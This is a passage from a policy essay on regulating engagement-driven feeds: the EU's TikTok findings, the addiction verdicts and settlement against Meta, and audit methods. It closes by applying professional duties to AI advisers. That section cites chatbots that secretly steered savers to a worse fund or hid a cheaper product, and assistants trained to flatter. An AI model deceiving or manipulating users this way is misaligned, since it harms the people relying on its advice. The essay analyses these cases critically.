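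*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials examined roughly 20,000 videos for the November findings, with help from specialists in mental health and system design. The officials chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, and argued that repetition makes them damaging. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking the results. An analysis of videos can show how often a feed repeats a topic, but measuring how the repetition affects people would require an experiment that varies it at random.

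TikTok may already have data from such a comparison. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which showed that TikTok had excluded a control group of about 10% of its users from design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone can't show whether the changes would have protected him, but comparing the whole control group with other users could show whether the changes reduced exposure, and possibly harm. However, withholding a protection from teenagers to measure its effect raises an ethical problem that a test of clickbait does not.

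### Replacing viewing time

The Commission's most specific demand is that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos. Officials say the "not interested" button stops working after a while because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over users' requests to see less of something.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a feed scores each video by its predicted watch time in seconds, and each tap on "not interested" subtracts 10 from the scores of similar videos. One user watches diet videos for an average of 40 seconds and other videos for 20. After one tap, diet videos still lead by 30 to 20. A second tap ties them, but if the effect of the taps fades over time, diet videos return to the top.

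Without viewing time, the feed would have much less data for choosing videos, because users rarely answer questionnaires, like or comment. A feed that relied on likes and comments could favour videos that provoke quick reactions, as Facebook's did when it rewarded reshares. TikTok could stop using viewing time to choose videos for a random group of users and measure their sleep and regret over several months. Their watch time would probably fall, but a fall alone would not show whether the change had helped or harmed them.

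The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Martin reports that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The word "solely" could make the provision easy to evade. In the earlier example of a two-item feed, the teaser scored 0.40 on engagement and the more worthwhile item scored 0.35. If the platform added the "worth my time" prediction with a weight of only 0.01, it would no longer rely solely on engagement, but the teaser would still rank first, by 0.403 to 0.357. Regulators would have to check whether the added signal changes what children see.

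### Objections to regulating design

Morgan thinks compulsive design is a serious harm but the Commission's legal case is weak. European law requires rules to be clear enough that a company can know in advance what it must do. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention infinite scroll or autoplay, and the Commission has not used its power to publish guidelines on addictive design. Morgan sees the February findings largely as an opening offer in a negotiation. A more favourable article on Verfassungsblog (2026) suggests they might be a "game-changer" because they go beyond illegal content to the design of the platform.

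Morgan's objection is stronger against the remedies than against the duty itself. Because the Act covers addiction, TikTok could have foreseen that it had to study compulsive use, but it would have been harder to foresee that the Commission would want it to disable infinite scroll.

In the United States, regulators must also respect the constitutional protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own content standards as expression. It left open whether this protection covers feeds that respond solely to how users behave. A feed based only on predicted engagement might therefore have less protection than one shaped by an editor, but real feeds usually combine engagement predictions with content rules.

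Regulators can avoid some of this difficulty by targeting features that work the same way whatever the video is about, such as autoplay. Rabbit holes are harder to separate from content, because a hundred cooking videos in a row may be harmless while a hundred about weight loss may not. A rule that limited repetition only for sad or diet-related videos would require someone to decide which videos count, even though officials said the TikTok case was not about removing content. Some people also seek out such videos, for example to hear from others who have recovered from an eating disorder. A general rule against using viewing time to recommend videos avoids these decisions, but it also affects people whose feeds don't harm them.

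Changing a default partly addresses the objection that adults have a right to watch what they enjoy. If Meta turned off autoplay by default, anyone who wanted it could turn it back on. A ban would need stronger evidence because it would also apply to people who had thought about autoplay and preferred it.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for damage to a young woman's mental health. She says her addiction to the two platforms began in childhood. The verdict came a day after a New Mexico verdict against the industry (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). An appeal could still change the result.

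A jury in a case like this decides whether the companies' conduct probably contributed to one person's injury. It cannot compare her with a version of herself who never used the apps. Its verdict covers whole products, so it doesn't separate the effect of recommendations from the effects of notifications or messages from other users. Lawyers and judges also select which of many similar claims go to trial first, so the plaintiffs in early trials aren't a random sample of users.

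The verdict can be right even if feeds have almost no effect on the average user. If a feed lowered well-being by 0.5 standard deviations for one user in a hundred and affected no one else, the average effect would be 0.005 standard deviations, far too small for the *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* to detect. But a verdict cannot show how many users suffer such harm.

Internal documents have a similar limitation. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published Facebook research in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that for 11 of the 12 problems covered, including loneliness and anxiety, more girls with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Both statements rely on what girls believed about the app's effect, with no comparison group. Such documents are good evidence of what a company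 knew, which matters when a court decides whether it misled the public, but weaker evidence of how its product affected users.

### The states' case against Meta

The *Journal*'s reports helped prompt a much larger case. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding the harm, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial began in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Damages could exceed $1 trillion by some projections (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*). According to Law360's *'Profits Won'*, the states' lawyer told the jury that Meta had put profit ahead of safety, while Meta called its safety practices "best-in-class".

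Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states after about a week of trial, before the jury reached a verdict (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) puts the maximum at $16.8 billion. The settlement does not establish that the states' claims were true, since a company facing such large potential damages might settle even a case it expected to win. It also ended testimony before Mark Zuckerberg, whom the states had been expected to call, could take the stand.

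The payment equals about 31 days of Meta's 2025 revenue, while the $6 million Los Angeles award equals about 16 minutes. A single verdict of that size gives the company little financial reason to redesign its products, but thousands of similar claims or a case brought by many states might give it one.

Under the proposed settlement, Meta will put a hard cap on children's daily use, add pauses, and stop push notifications during weekday school hours. It will also strengthen age checks and parental controls and limit features such as like counts. Ortutay's list includes no change to the ranking system's goal, so a child could spend less time on a feed that still chooses posts in the same way. Hiding like counts did not measurably improve well-being in Instagram's own test, so limiting them may do little by itself. The states could learn much more if Meta introduced the measures at different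 times in randomly chosen areas and gave independent researchers the results.

### Better Feeds and how to check compliance

In its *Better Feeds* proposals of March 2025, the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls for platforms to optimise for long-term user value, but leaves them free to choose how. A platform might ask users directly what they want, or learn it from deliberate actions that take some effort. The Institute also suggests that small groups of users could study the question in depth and that platforms could apply their conclusions more widely. These groups would have time to consider trade-offs that a one-tap survey can't cover. However, people willing to spend several days discussing feeds may want something different from other users.

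This flexibility makes compliance harder to judge, because a platform could call almost any measure long-term value. The Institute proposes that outsiders survey users about regret and loss of control. Such a survey would not need access to the algorithm, and it could be fairly small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

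*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who report regret. If 30% of one platform's users regretted their last session and 25% of another's did, about 1,250 people from each would be enough.

The share of users who report regret can fall even if the feed does not improve. If 30 of 100 users regret their time on a platform and ten of those 30 leave, only 20 of the remaining 90, or 22%, report regret. An outside survey should therefore follow people who quit as well as those who stay. It should also ask about sleep or time use, since people may stop regretting a habit once they accept it.

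Outsiders can check specific features with test accounts. For example, they could have 200 accounts watch diet videos, tap "not interested" on half of the accounts, and count the diet videos each account receives over the next month. This would show whether the button works, but not how real viewers feel. To learn how viewers feel, researchers could ask volunteers to share and rate their feeds, as Milli and colleagues did. Only the platform can easily run a long holdout on ordinary users, so a regulator that wants to know about slow effects would have to require one and have an independent auditor check the results.

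### What professional duties would ask of an AI adviser

Financial advisers and doctors can't justify bad advice by showing that the client liked it. Since 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Investment advisers owe clients a broader fiduciary duty under a 1940 law. It consists of a duty of care, which concerns the quality of the advice, and a duty of loyalty, which concerns conflicts of interest.

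The chatbot that secretly steered savers towards the worse fund would fail on both counts. Flattery is a harder case because a flattering assistant may have nothing to sell, but its developer still has a conflict of interest if it profits from repeat use and trains the assistant to keep people coming back. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts created by technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving the general duties in place.

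EU rules require firms to learn about a client's knowledge, finances, goals and ability to bear losses before giving personal investment advice. Under these rules, an adviser could not offer people aggressive or conservative pension portfolios at random, as the researchers did in South Korea, even if many people accepted them.

The law also offers a way to distinguish bad advice from bad luck. The SEC judges a broker's recommendation by the circumstances at the time, not in hindsight. For an AI adviser, this would mean checking whether a recommendation was reasonable given the facts available, even if the market later fell. The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires financial firms to monitor whether retail customers get good outcomes. If a firm found thousands of unsuitable portfolios, that would point to a fault in the adviser, whereas a single saver's loss may be chance.

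Medical rules put more emphasis on what the person needs to know. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A shopping chatbot held to that standard could not have hidden the cheaper dishwasher, even though the customer was satisfied with the expensive one. Patients can still refuse the treatment their doctor recommends. An AI adviser could likewise improve its advice by including unwelcome information, and still leave the decision to the user.

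These duties mostly bind licensed professionals and regulated firms. A bank that advises customers through a chatbot remains responsible for the advice, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant may owe no such duty to someone who asks it about a pension or chest pain. To extend the rules, lawmakers would have to decide when an answer becomes personal advice. Bot Mutiny reports that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, which would require OpenAI to assess systemic risks to society and its users as a whole. The designation would not give an individual user the loyalty that a client can expect from a financial adviser.
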